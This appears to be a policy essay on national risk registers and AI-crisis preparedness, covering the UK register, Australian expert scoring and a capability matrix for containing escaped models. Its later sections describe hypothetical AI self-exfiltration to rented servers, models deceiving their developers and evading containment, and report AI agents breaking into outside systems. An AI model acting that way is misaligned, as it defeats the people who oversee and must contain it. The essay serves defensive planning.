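The death toll doesn't measure the quality of the assessment. After the first wave, Britain had the highest cumulative excess mortality (deaths above the normal number) in Europe. But many people were already in poor health, public services had little spare capacity, and ministers made important decisions after the virus arrived. Hallett claims only that better preparation might have avoided some of the harm.

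### What the critics recommended

The Lords committee, which started work during the pandemic, looked at risks of every kind. It found that the national assessment gave too little weight to unlikely disasters and handled slow-moving or connected risks badly. It wanted planners to concentrate on consequences that many emergencies share, and to keep a short separate list of extreme risks that need special plans. It also proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would set standards and audit what departments had done.

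The government had already commissioned a review of the 2019 method from the Royal Academy of Engineering, a national body of senior engineers. The academy gave the government thirteen recommendations in 2021 and published them in *Building resilience* in 2023. It recommended a range of scenarios for each risk and a separate process for chronic risks, which build up or persist over time. It also argued that the government should not set priorities mainly by likelihood, because assessors often can't estimate it with confidence. It suggested trialling a matrix that plots impact against preparedness as an alternative to the usual one.

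Hallett agrees that likelihood should count for less. But a preparedness matrix can also be wrong. In 2019 British officials believed they were very well prepared for a pandemic, and their documents referred to a SARS plan that no one has found. They would probably have given themselves a high score for pandemic preparedness. The matrix would be an improvement only if someone independent checked the ratings, so the Lords' proposal for audits seems at least as important as the choice of axes.

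By 2026 the government had adopted some of the main recommendations and parts of others.

| Recommendation | Made by | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use several scenarios for a risk | Lords committee, Academy | Broader pandemic scenarios since 2022; wider use still under review |
| Look further ahead | Lords committee | Five years for hazards, but two for threats |
| Rely less on likelihood | Lords committee, Academy | The public register still has a matrix of likelihood and impact |
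| Map the connections between risks | Academy | A pilot scheme, but Hallett saw no evidence of progress in the government's update of December 2023 |
| Publish more | Lords committee | A much fuller public register; the full assessment is still classified |
| Have outsiders check preparedness | Lords committee | A pilot of independent panels in December 2025 |
| Give one cabinet committee responsibility | Lords committee, Hallett | Done |
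| Hold regular exercises | Lords committee | A national programme |

The change in openness is easy to verify. According to *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the public register grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 89 in 2023. Many of the additions had previously appeared only in the confidential version. The information about the cabinet committee and the exercise programme comes from the UK government's own account of its progress.

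Other claims of adoption are vaguer. In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords' report, an agreement that commits them to very little. The Academy says the government carried out many of the Academy's recommendations in the next assessment. Two years after that assessment, Hallett found that the government still had not clearly explained how it would implement them more fully. According to the Hazards Forum (2026), a new Lords committee on national resilience also has the connections between risks on its agenda and was due to report by the end of November 2026.

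### Two old complaints about the method

According to the Academy, assessors using the 2019 British method included a risk if it could plausibly occur within two years, but scored its likelihood over just one. Critics often say, less precisely, that the British assessment covers only the next two years. The Lords committee made this criticism in 2021, when Vallance told it that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer".

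The complaint no longer applies to pandemics and other hazards, which assessors now score over five years, but it still applies to malicious threats. Some critics also find five years too short. In the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, asked the minister for assurances that the government would look further ahead.

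The longer period has also changed some scores. Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year. Under the 2019 method, it would have fallen into the lowest likelihood class, below 1 in 500. The 2026 classes have the same boundaries but apply to the chance over five years, which is about 1 in 200. The hazard therefore moves up a class even though its yearly chance hasn't changed, and someone comparing an old register with a new one could easily mistake this for a growing risk.

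The other complaint is that the assessment excludes very unlikely disasters. Mengesha and colleagues put the cut-off at a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. The published scales don't show whether this cut-off exists. Their lowest probability class has no lower limit, so it could hold a disaster with a chance of 1 in a million, but only if officials had included that disaster in the assessment. The Academy mentions a plausibility test for the 2019 method but gives no number. Officials can leave out a disaster they consider implausible even without a numerical cut-off.

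### Do the assessments change decisions?

The government can improve its method of assessing risk and still ignore the results. In November 2026 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for parliament, published a study of how well central government bodies manage risk and whether this improves their decisions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 58 per cent of the risk professionals polled said they typically become involved too late to shape decisions. Only 47 per cent said that risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept, informs decisions.

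Risk professionals have an obvious interest in saying that people should listen to them more, but the auditors also looked for major decisions that risk advice had changed and found limited evidence of any. The auditors noted that the heads of risk teams are often too junior to attend the meetings where senior officials make decisions. The number of chief risk officers in government has more than doubled in a decade, so appointing more of them doesn't seem to be enough.

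In June 2026, most departments reported that more than half of their main risks exceeded the limits they had set. Some may lack the money or staff to reduce those risks, and others may have set limits they could never meet. In either case, the limits do little to control the risks.

The study covers everyday problems such as fraud, staff shortages and failing projects as well as national emergencies, so it isn't a direct test of the national risk assessment. It does show a similar failure to act on known problems. The British Library, for example, had identified the danger of giving more outside companies access to its computer systems, but attackers broke in before it made the changes it had planned.

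### A plan that somebody used

The assessments have also had successes, though the best-documented one is local. After days of heavy rain in the summer of 2019, part of the spillway (the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam) collapsed at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire. A complete breach would have threatened lives in the town of Whaley Bridge, so the authorities temporarily evacuated 1,500 people.

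The emergency services had a plan for this event. It mapped where the water would flow, and therefore who would have to leave, which roads to close and where responders should meet. The Lords committee called the plan "invaluable" and wanted the law to require one for every reservoir.

The plan existed because the local resilience forum chose to spend some leftover money on it. No law required it, and it did not come from the national assessment. The evidence for its value comes mainly from the chief constable, who chaired the forum. Because the dam did not give way, nobody knows whether the map was accurate or how many lives the plan would have saved. But it shows how a specific scenario can produce something useful, since the police could not have learned which roads to close from a general entry for "reservoir failure" in a national register.

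Evidence of results is scarcer in the Netherlands. Mennen and van Tuyll credit the influenza scenario with producing continuity plans. COVID-19 offered a chance to test those plans by comparing companies that had good ones with companies that did not. Neither Vlek's criticisms nor the minister's case for the 2015 reforms includes a measure of how much harm the system has prevented.

### Why success is hard to measure

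A collection of well-known crises will make national risk assessments look worse than they are, because failures lead to inquiries while prevented disasters usually leave no evidence. If a government repairs a dam because of an assessment and the dam then holds, people may conclude that the repair was unnecessary.

A single crisis, or its absence, is also weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose two teams that seemed equally credible had put the chance of a pandemic within five years at 10 per cent and 20 per cent. A pandemic in that period would make the second team twice as credible as the first, while no pandemic would make the first team only slightly more credible than the second, by a ratio of 90 to 80.

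Claims about severity are easier to test than claims about likelihood. If one event kills a thousand times as many people as the reasonable worst case, that is strong evidence that planners set the worst case too low. COVID-19 is therefore much clearer evidence against the scenario for emerging diseases than against any likelihood score.

A government could test its probabilities better by checking many risks together. If twenty unrelated risks each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring over five years, about two should occur. The chance of six or more is about 1 per cent, so six would suggest that the assessors had underestimated the risks. Officials would have to decide beforehand what counts as an occurrence, since few real events match a scenario exactly, and allow for risks that tend to occur together.

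Governments don't need to wait five years to test their capabilities, because an exercise can reveal weaknesses while there is still time to address them. Exercise Cygnus exposed serious weaknesses more than three years before the pandemic.

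## How do national risk assessments treat advanced AI?

Before COVID-19, British planners had scenarios for an influenza pandemic and a small outbreak of SARS, but none for a coronavirus pandemic. They may have left a similar gap for advanced AI. The British risk register treats AI mainly as something that makes other emergencies more likely or more severe. Judging by the government's guide and announcements, it has no separate entry for an AI system that nobody can control.

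### Three editions of the British register

AI first appeared in the UK's National Risk Register in 2023, when the government flagged it as a strategic risk, according to Tech Monitor. Critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond. In the foreword to the *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), ministers mentioned AI alongside the war in Ukraine, COVID-19 and climate change in describing how the country's risks were changing.

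In the January 2025 edition, the UK government listed AI as a chronic risk. It defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, while acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response. In July 2025 it published its first separate assessment of chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which has 26 entries, including one on AI.

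The UK government's entry on AI describes biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and lower tax revenue. It also links AI to two acute risks, because attackers could use it to carry out more sophisticated cyber-attacks or design biological weapons. It doesn't mention AI systems escaping their developers' control. The closest it comes is saying that AI could advance faster than safety measures. The entry gives no likelihood or impact score and names no responsible department. The government explains that its usual scoring works less well for systemic, long-lasting risks.

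More than half of the sources cited in the AI entry date from 2023 or earlier, so parts of it were already old when it came out. The government plans a new edition before the current parliament ends, which could mean 2029. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was preparing to tell a parliamentary committee that the most advanced models were improving "much faster than anyone expected", Cyprus Mail reported.

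The government added seven risks to the register in July 2026, although its guide and press release together name eight. The Cabinet Office linked the new entries for cyber-attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. The guide still gives AI itself as an example of a chronic risk.

In February, a member of parliament asked whether the next edition of the national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that the science and technology department kept these scenarios in a separate AI risk register. He neither promised to add them to the national register nor ruled it out.

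### The official attack on a water company

One of the new entries closely resembles the invented attack on the water company. A hostile actor installs destructive software in a water company's control systems, and the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. A large population loses its water supply and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the government puts the likelihood at 5 to 25 per cent and rates the impact as "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

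The magazine calls that likelihood "highly unlikely", while the UK Government calls the same range "high" when it discusses pandemics. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the event probably won't happen but is more likely than most others in the register. The range covers a two-year period. Over the five years used for hazards such as floods, it would be about 12 to 51 per cent if the yearly chance stayed the same.

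The score doesn't show how much AI contributes to the risk. If AI raised the two-year chance of such an attack from 6 to 24 per cent, the attack would be four times as likely, but its likelihood score would still be 4. The government could therefore take AI fully into account without readers of the register seeing any difference.

### The cyber centre's forecast

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned the country to expect AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that ransomware attackers, who lock victims' computers and demand payment, will use AI-powered malware against such infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The NCSC's chief executive,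 Richard Horne, said that China probably intends to use AI against British infrastructure and is best placed to do so. China has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

The NCSC's forecast and the register's estimate for the water attack concern different events, so their probabilities can differ widely without conflicting. On the scale that British intelligence analysts normally use, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent. If the NCSC meant it that way, its figure is far higher than the register's 5 to 25 per cent. However, the NCSC's forecast would come true if AI-powered ransomware hit a single hospital and caused a day of cancelled appointments, while the register describes one severe attack on one kind of target. If the chance of some AI-powered attack is 85 per cent and one in ten such attacks is as bad as the water scenario, the chance of a severe one is about 8.5 per cent,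 which is within the register's range.

The forecast is useful to a hospital deciding whether to replace its old computers this year. The register is more useful for deciding how many water tankers a region needs, because it describes the consequences. A planner who combined the NCSC's 80 to 90 per cent with the register's months of disruption would greatly overstate the risk.

According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC had already warned that summer that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known weaknesses by 2028, and it had handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May. Its later "highly likely" statement was about ransomware, so the change in wording doesn't necessarily mean the NCSC had become more worried.

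### What the word "chronic" changes

An acute risk enters the British planning system directly. A chronic risk mostly enters it through the acute risks that it affects.

| | Acute risk | AI as a chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A lead department assesses it and plans for it | The published entry names none |
| Assessment | A reasonable worst-case scenario with scores for likelihood and impact | A description of evidence, weak points and possible futures, without scores |
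| Emergency plan | The lead department has to plan for it | AI affects a plan if it changes an acute scenario |
| Capability testing | Officials compare the scenario's consequences with the country's response capabilities | AI affects the test if it changes those consequences |

The scenario matters most because planners base everything that follows on it. In its 2023 risk register, for example, the UK government listed the capabilities needed to respond to each acute risk.

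Whenever the government updates the national assessment, it requires the owner of each acute risk to show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in that risk and make it worse. For the water attack, the owner could consider whether AI now helps criminals find flaws in control software faster. This rule may be enough to keep an existing scenario realistic.

The rule doesn't work for an event that isn't a worse version of one already on the list. If an AI model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented servers, no water or health official has a reason to include that in their own scenario. Without a reasonable worst case, the planning assumptions contain no figures for the event, and officials may never test whether anyone has the power to shut the servers down. The science department may have done some of this work for its AI risk register, but that doesn't necessarily involve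 the hospitals and local forums that would deal with the consequences.

### Should AI have its own entries?

One good reason to treat AI as a driver of other risks is that the emergency often looks the same with or without it, as in the water example. Horne argues that AI lets attackers exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years, rather than giving them new ways to attack. If he is right, much of the remedy is to replace old systems, which the country should have done anyway.

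One entry for "AI" would also be too vague to score. It would combine biased hiring decisions, fake election videos and biological weapons, and no single likelihood could describe all three. Separate entries for every AI-enabled attack could easily lead planners to count the same event twice, because the register would list both a cyber-attack on a water company and an AI-enabled version of the same attack.

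However, if assessors treat AI only as a driver of other risks, they can easily miss what it could do to several sectors at once. Suppose attackers use AI to find a flaw in software that water companies, hospitals and police forces all rely on. Each risk owner may raise their estimate slightly, but none has to plan for all three services failing in the same week, when they would all need the same specialists.

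Loss of control is the clearest case for a separate entry because it can be a discrete event with a start date, which is how the government defines an acute risk. Smaller incidents have already happened. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several of Anthropic's Claude models breached outside systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website for health insurance statistics, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

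None of these incidents was a national emergency, so they don't prove that a severe AI incident is likely. But if British planners wrote the scenario assuming that the next incident would be about as serious as the last one, they could repeat the mistake they made with SARS.

Nobody can give loss of control a credible likelihood, but that need not keep it out of the register, because the government has accepted very uncertain estimates elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government gives a large digital outage a likelihood from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. It could publish an equally wide range for loss of control. The government's argument that scoring doesn't suit chronic risks applies well to a gradual loss of human influence, but much less well to a sudden event such as a model escaping.

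I think it would be best to keep AI-assisted attacks within the existing cyber and biological entries, add an acute entry for loss of control, and leave the slow social and economic effects in the chronic analysis.

The UK government has partly accepted the case for treating advanced AI as an emergency. It believes that serious incidents with autonomous AI could develop faster and spread more widely than its existing emergency arrangements can handle (Qazinform). In March 2026, Narayan told parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress in AI (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, as AI minister, he announced that the digital department, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute would develop ways to contain such incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The government has also committed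 £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor and respond to out-of-control AI agents (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*).

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that the October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. A duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and it might apply to the hospitals and utilities attacked rather than to AI companies.

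The £40 million shows that ministers can act on a risk that isn't in the register. But without a published scenario, outsiders can't tell how many escaped models the unit is meant to handle or whether £40 million is enough.

### How other countries place AI

American intelligence agencies assess AI mainly as a matter of competition between states. PRIA's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary on the agencies' yearly report, says the agencies regard AI and quantum computing as central to strategic competition. PRIA notes that this view strengthens the case for export controls, chip policies and industrial spending. These measures might slow a rival, but they wouldn't help much if an American company lost control of its own model.

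The national risk register that President Trump ordered in 2025 might not fill that gap, because it is meant to cover "natural" and "malign" risks, and an AI system that escapes by accident is arguably neither.

The Dutch method for scoring gradual processes, which has no British equivalent, could also cover AI. Analysts could estimate how likely people are to lose much of their economic influence to AI between, say, 2036 and 2041. Ministers could then compare that estimate with those for other risks, though it would probably be very unreliable. But the Dutch analysts did not score long-term developments in their 2022 assessment, which is closer to the British approach.

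| Assessment | Type | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK: National Risk Register, 2026 | Scored acute risks | A chronic risk that makes acute ones worse, especially cyber-attacks |
| UK: Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | Unscored long-term risks | One of 26 entries, mostly about misuse, bias and jobs |
| UK: the science department's AI risk register | A separate register for AI | Covers all AI risks, including loss of control |
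| United States: Annual Threat Assessment, 2026 | Yearly report by the intelligence agencies | A field of strategic competition |
| Netherlands: 2012 method | Scored scenarios, including gradual processes | Analysts could score a gradual AI risk over a later period |
| Australia: expert study, 2025 | Research outside government, using the British method | Five AI threats with their own scores |

### Testing the British method on AI

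Australia has no national risk assessment, so researchers used the British method to score AI's risks. *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes the results. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until the government worked out which risks existing regulators could handle.

The researchers asked 64 experts in AI and governance about five threats:

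- unreliable agents: people rely on AI agents that make things up or aren't competent
- unauthorised behaviour: an agent pursues goals its user didn't give it or exceeds its authority
- misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify: someone removes the safety measures or adds dangerous abilities
- access to dangerous capabilities: AI makes it easier for more people to carry out cyber-attacks or build biological and other weapons
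- loss of control: a developer can no longer control a model, for example because it copies itself or gets around its containment

The experts estimated the chance that each threat would cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in damage) in Australia within five years. They also estimated how severe the harm would be if it happened, and judged whether current government measures were adequate.

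The experts gave the highest priority to access to dangerous capabilities. They put its likelihood at 40 to 50 per cent and expected 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year, if it occurred. They put the likelihood of loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent. Depending on the threat, 78 to 93 per cent of the experts called existing safeguards inadequate. The researchers point out that Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and in aircraft, but nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI.

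The study concludes that, by British standards, loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequences, and that all five threats exceed traditional ones such as terrorist attacks on public transport. It shows that assessors can apply an ordinary national method to AI and get usable answers. The comparison with pandemics is much weaker, for three reasons.

The likelihoods measure different things. The British assessment estimates the chance of a reasonable worst case, while the Australian experts estimated the chance of any harm above a fairly low threshold, which a single costly cyber-attack could exceed. If an expert included small incidents when estimating likelihood but assumed a disaster when estimating harm, the combined result would be too high.

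The periods also differ, because the British would assess the deliberate use of AI for weapons or cyber-attacks over two years. Converted as before, a 40 to 50 per cent chance over five years is about 18 to 24 per cent over two. The threat's likelihood score would then be 4, instead of the 5 it would get without the conversion.

The scores also came from different people, with AI specialists scoring the AI threats and British departments and their expert panels scoring the pandemics and terrorist attacks. As in the Delphi study of AI risks, specialists may worry most about their own field. A fairer test would have one group score both, or at least have experts on pandemics and terrorism challenge the AI scores.

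In the same article, the researchers also call for an Australian AI safety institute, wider infrastructure laws and rules for AI developers. Taking a side on policy doesn't make the experts' answers wrong, but it is a reason for a government to repeat the exercise with its own sample. The researchers have made that easier by offering regulators and security agencies their method, threat definitions and test scenarios.

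### What national security professionals expect

Officials who help write national assessments may be more worried about loss of control than the published documents suggest. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 specialists, carried out between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. About 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

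Seventy-two per cent of respondents put hostile use of AI among their top three threats to American security, more than chose any other threat. Automated disinformation came second. This fits the official focus on rivals and attackers. But the median respondent also gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

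If the yearly chance stayed the same, a 33 per cent chance over ten years would equal about 18 per cent over five, close to the Australian figure for loss of control. The agreement is probably partly a coincidence, because the Australian experts were estimating the chance of serious harm, and an AI system could operate outside human control without hurting anyone. The yearly chance is also likely to change as AI improves.

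The median was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. A planner who entered only the median in a register would leave out the most important result, which is how much the respondents disagreed. They also disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered, which affects plans more directly. A government can keep a small team on call if it expects clear warning, but if it expects none, it has to monitor AI systems all the time.

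Of the survey respondents who estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe and also said what level they personally considered acceptable, 61 per cent put the risk at or above that level. This result reflects how little catastrophic risk many of them are willing to accept, at least as much as how likely they think a catastrophe is. For example, the 61 per cent includes anyone who estimates the risk at 1 per cent and would accept 1 per cent. Only about a quarter of respondents gave a global catastrophe by 2050 a chance of 10 per cent or more.

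The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. The think tank says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting such estimates. The mix of respondents may matter more than the funding. More than 93 per cent of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the survey is a poor guide to what the average defence official thinks. In the foreword, the think tank's chief executive and a retired general write that the sample size was meant to prevent bias in either direction, but a larger sample reduces random error, not bias from who chooses to take part.

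Respondents thought the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats were in speed of response, the legal framework and coordination, rather than in the technology. A likelihood score wouldn't show any of these gaps.

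## What would governments need to be able to do in an AI crisis?

The American specialists' complaints about speed, law and coordination are too general for a ministry to plan from. A planner needs to know which official could order which company to switch off which machines, and how quickly. Mengesha and colleagues tried for that level of detail in a small pilot in the summer of 2026, and several think tanks have written plans for particular kinds of AI crisis. That same summer, AI agents broke into a private company and an Australian government website, and these break-ins provide a modest test of the proposals.

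### Building the matrix

Mengesha and colleagues divide each of their four classes of AI risk along three axes with two values each, which gives eight combinations per class.

| Class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the AI capability | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or hasn't been improving itself |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised use | AI acts alone or a person approves |
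| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised use | Few or many hold the AI capability |
| AI and cyber-attacks | Intended or unintended | Few or many hold the AI capability | AI acts alone or a person approves |

Half of the biological combinations, for example, are unintended, so the set can include an accident at a legitimate laboratory as well as a terrorist attack.

A matrix matches the scenarios against 65 government capabilities. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". For each combination of scenario and capability, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and then grade the capability on two scales.

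| Criterion | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, because nothing can replace it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Negligible, partial, major |
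| Side effects | How much harm would its use cause? | Low, significant, severe |

If a capability isn't applicable, raters leave the other answers blank. They grade effectiveness and side effects separately because some measures score high on both. For example, shutting down a country's internet might stop a rogue AI system but also keep hospitals from working, and a combined score would make the shutdown look mediocre rather than dangerous.

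### Switching off the rented servers

In the example of the model that copies itself from its developer's computers to rented servers, governments would need to be able to cut those servers off. In this version, one developer holds the model, the copies cause tangible harm by disrupting hospitals, and the model hasn't been improving itself. The timeline and all the ratings are invented.

Raters first have to decide when the government would use the power. They divide the scenario into points in time and ask three questions at each one.

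| Time | Situation | Is there a need? | Would the government know, and agree to act? | Could it reach the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The model copies itself and nobody notices | Yes | No | No |
| Day 2 | The developer warns the government but can't find the copies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Day 3 | A cloud company finds them on 40 machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Day 6 | They are running on 2,000 machines in nine countries | Yes | Yes | Only some |

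Day 3 is the first point with three "yes" answers, so raters judge the capability as if the government used it then. Cutting off 40 machines would end the crisis, so they rate its effectiveness as major. Nothing else would stop the copies, so they rate the capability as necessary. Some of the machines also run a hospital's appointment system, so they rate the side effects as significant.

For the deployable gate, raters look for the last point before delay makes the result worse, which is also day 3 here. A competent government without a prepared law or a contact at the cloud company probably could not get the machines switched off that day, so the capability fails this gate and the government would have to build it beforehand.

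Finally, the government applies a decision rule. Suppose the raters also classified the scenario as a global catastrophe, the middle of three severity levels.

| Rule | A capability counts if it is | Does the shut-off power count here? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, and without severe side effects | Yes |
| Decisive only | Of major effect, and without severe side effects | Yes |
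| Do no harm | At least partly effective, with low side effects | No |
| Load-bearing | Necessary and at least partly effective | Yes |
| Worst case | Load-bearing in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence | No |

Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it counts. The rules show whether a capability is worth having. None of them use the deployable gate, which shows whether the government has to prepare the capability in advance.

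Small judgements and differences in definition can change the answers. If the cloud company would switch off the machines on request, a rater could decide that the legal power isn't necessary, and the load-bearing rule would then exclude it. Mengesha and colleagues give two versions of the worst-case rule, and the power would count under the one that includes global catastrophes.

### Does coordination come first?

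In the pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that, if this holds up in a larger study, a government could start working on coordination before deciding how likely an AI crisis is or how much risk it will accept. As inexpensive first steps, they suggest choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which working contacts the government already has with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators.

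Those steps are worth taking, but the ranking supports them less strongly than it seems to. Under four of the five rules, a capability counts even if it is only partly effective, and the worst-case rule is a narrower version of the load-bearing rule, so some agreement between them is inevitable. The rule that requires a major effect gives a very different order. Mobilising institutions helps in many crises, but it meets this rule in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off deployed AI systems meets it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability.

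One of the rating conventions may also favour coordination. Raters judge each capability as if whatever it depends on were missing and whatever must follow it were in place. They would therefore judge a crisis meeting as if someone could carry out its decisions, and the shut-off power as if nobody had found the servers. Mengesha and colleagues chose this convention to assess each capability on its own merits. In a real crisis, however, a well-run meeting achieves little if nobody there can get a server switched off.

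The results for loss of control are the most worrying. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 capabilities, and 12 of them were indispensable in at least one loss-of-control scenario. They argue that a government missing any one of those 12 might as well have none. If a response needs 12 things to work and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the response succeeds 28 per cent of the time. But 12 is the maximum for a single scenario, and the number of indispensable capabilities varied as much within a class of scenario as between classes. A capability also counts as indispensable if it is necessary but only partly effective. For example, shutting down half of an AI's copies wouldn't end the crisis, but it might gain the government several days.

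At the other extreme, no capability was indispensable in "Winning the AGI Race", a scenario about concentration of power. Either the list lacks the right capabilities, or an emergency response is the wrong remedy for that problem.

The pilot also estimated how often a government would need a capability that it couldn't improvise:

- loss of control: 62 per cent
- concentration of power: 57 per cent
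- AI and biology: 38 per cent
- AI and cyber-attacks: 36 per cent

The published chart doesn't show whether these are shares of all pairs in the matrix or only of pairs where the capability applies, so the comparison between classes is more useful than the figures themselves. The order is plausible because countries already have health agencies and cyber-defence centres, while few have anyone responsible for recapturing an AI system. The lower figures could still be too optimistic, because raters assumed a generally competent government. Britain's missing SARS plan shows how far a real government can fall short of that.

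Scenarios classed as global catastrophes called for nine of the 13 capabilities. Existential scenarios added the other four, which were the ability to contain computing power, AI models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government that considers extinction too remote to plan for would therefore mainly need to decide whether to go without containment. However, it might still need containment in the cyber scenarios, which the severity ratings didn't cover.

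All these findings come from a very small exercise. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They say the ranking is tentative. The number of scenarios is also uncertain. The design implies 32, but they describe the full matrix as 65 by 28 and compare 29 scenarios with the British government's AI worlds. The scores of 4 and 32 per cent would fit one and nine scenarios out of 28. With 28 scenarios, the seven existential ones would make up 25 per cent of the set instead of 22.

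A full 65-by-28 matrix has 1,820 pairs, and the pilot covered about a fifth of them. Language models were also tried for some of the rating, but the paper accepts that someone would first have to check their answers against those of experts. The pilot shows that a small team can carry out the method, but it is too early to use the scores to divide a budget.

### What the other plans recommend

Earlier proposals reached similar conclusions without a matrix. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three crises: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. (Mengesha and colleagues write that earlier plans each cover a single class of risk, which is unfair to this one.)

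In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to speed up its own research tenfold. Tests suggest the model could soon break out of the company's systems, and the staff can't tell whether it is deceiving them. A few worried employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to call. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and auditors working inside the companies. They also pointed out that the national preparedness report didn't cover risks from AI.

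RAND has studied loss of control in more detail. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) identifies gaps in detection, in the thresholds for escalating a warning, and in containment. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. It gives priority to three capabilities, one of which is a response plan made beforehand. RAND published an outline for such a plan in the same month, October 2025.

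Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a report on AI security incidents in September 2025. The report covers emergency powers, incident reporting and a national strategy for AI security, according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by the lawyer Whittaker.

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) is written for an American administration that dislikes regulation. It presents preparation as a way to protect innovation, because a disaster could turn the public against AI, as nuclear accidents turned people against nuclear power. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office with technical expertise, lead on AI risks, supported by a working group that includes the National Security Council.

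| Task | What the plans propose | What they leave open or disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Wasil and colleagues: interviews with developers' staff, a hotline, auditors. CNAS: more information from developers, protection for whistleblowers. Centre for Long-Term Resilience: incident reporting | Whether companies must take part. CNAS would prepare compulsory rules in case voluntary sharing fails |
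| Ownership | Wasil and colleagues: an emergency unit. CNAS: one lead office. Mengesha and colleagues: a lead for each class of crisis | One lead for all AI crises, or several |
| Legal powers | Centre for Long-Term Resilience: emergency powers | The American lists have no general power to order a shutdown |
| Containment | Mengesha and colleagues: capabilities for four targets. Somani and colleagues: stronger security for models | How to contain a system that is already on computers abroad |
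| International contact | Wasil and colleagues: agreed red lines and fast emergency communication. CNAS: shared practices for incident response | How much to share with rivals. CNAS would include adversaries |

The plans agree most on the need to detect a crisis sooner and know who is in charge. They agree least on the power to contain one, although containment was the most decisive capability in the pilot. One reason may be that appointing a lead office is politically easy, while a power to switch off a company's computers will meet opposition from the start.

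This agreement doesn't independently confirm the pilot. Mengesha and colleagues took some of their government actions from the plans by RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Wasil and colleagues, so coordination and containment were bound to appear in both. The pilot adds a way to compare them.

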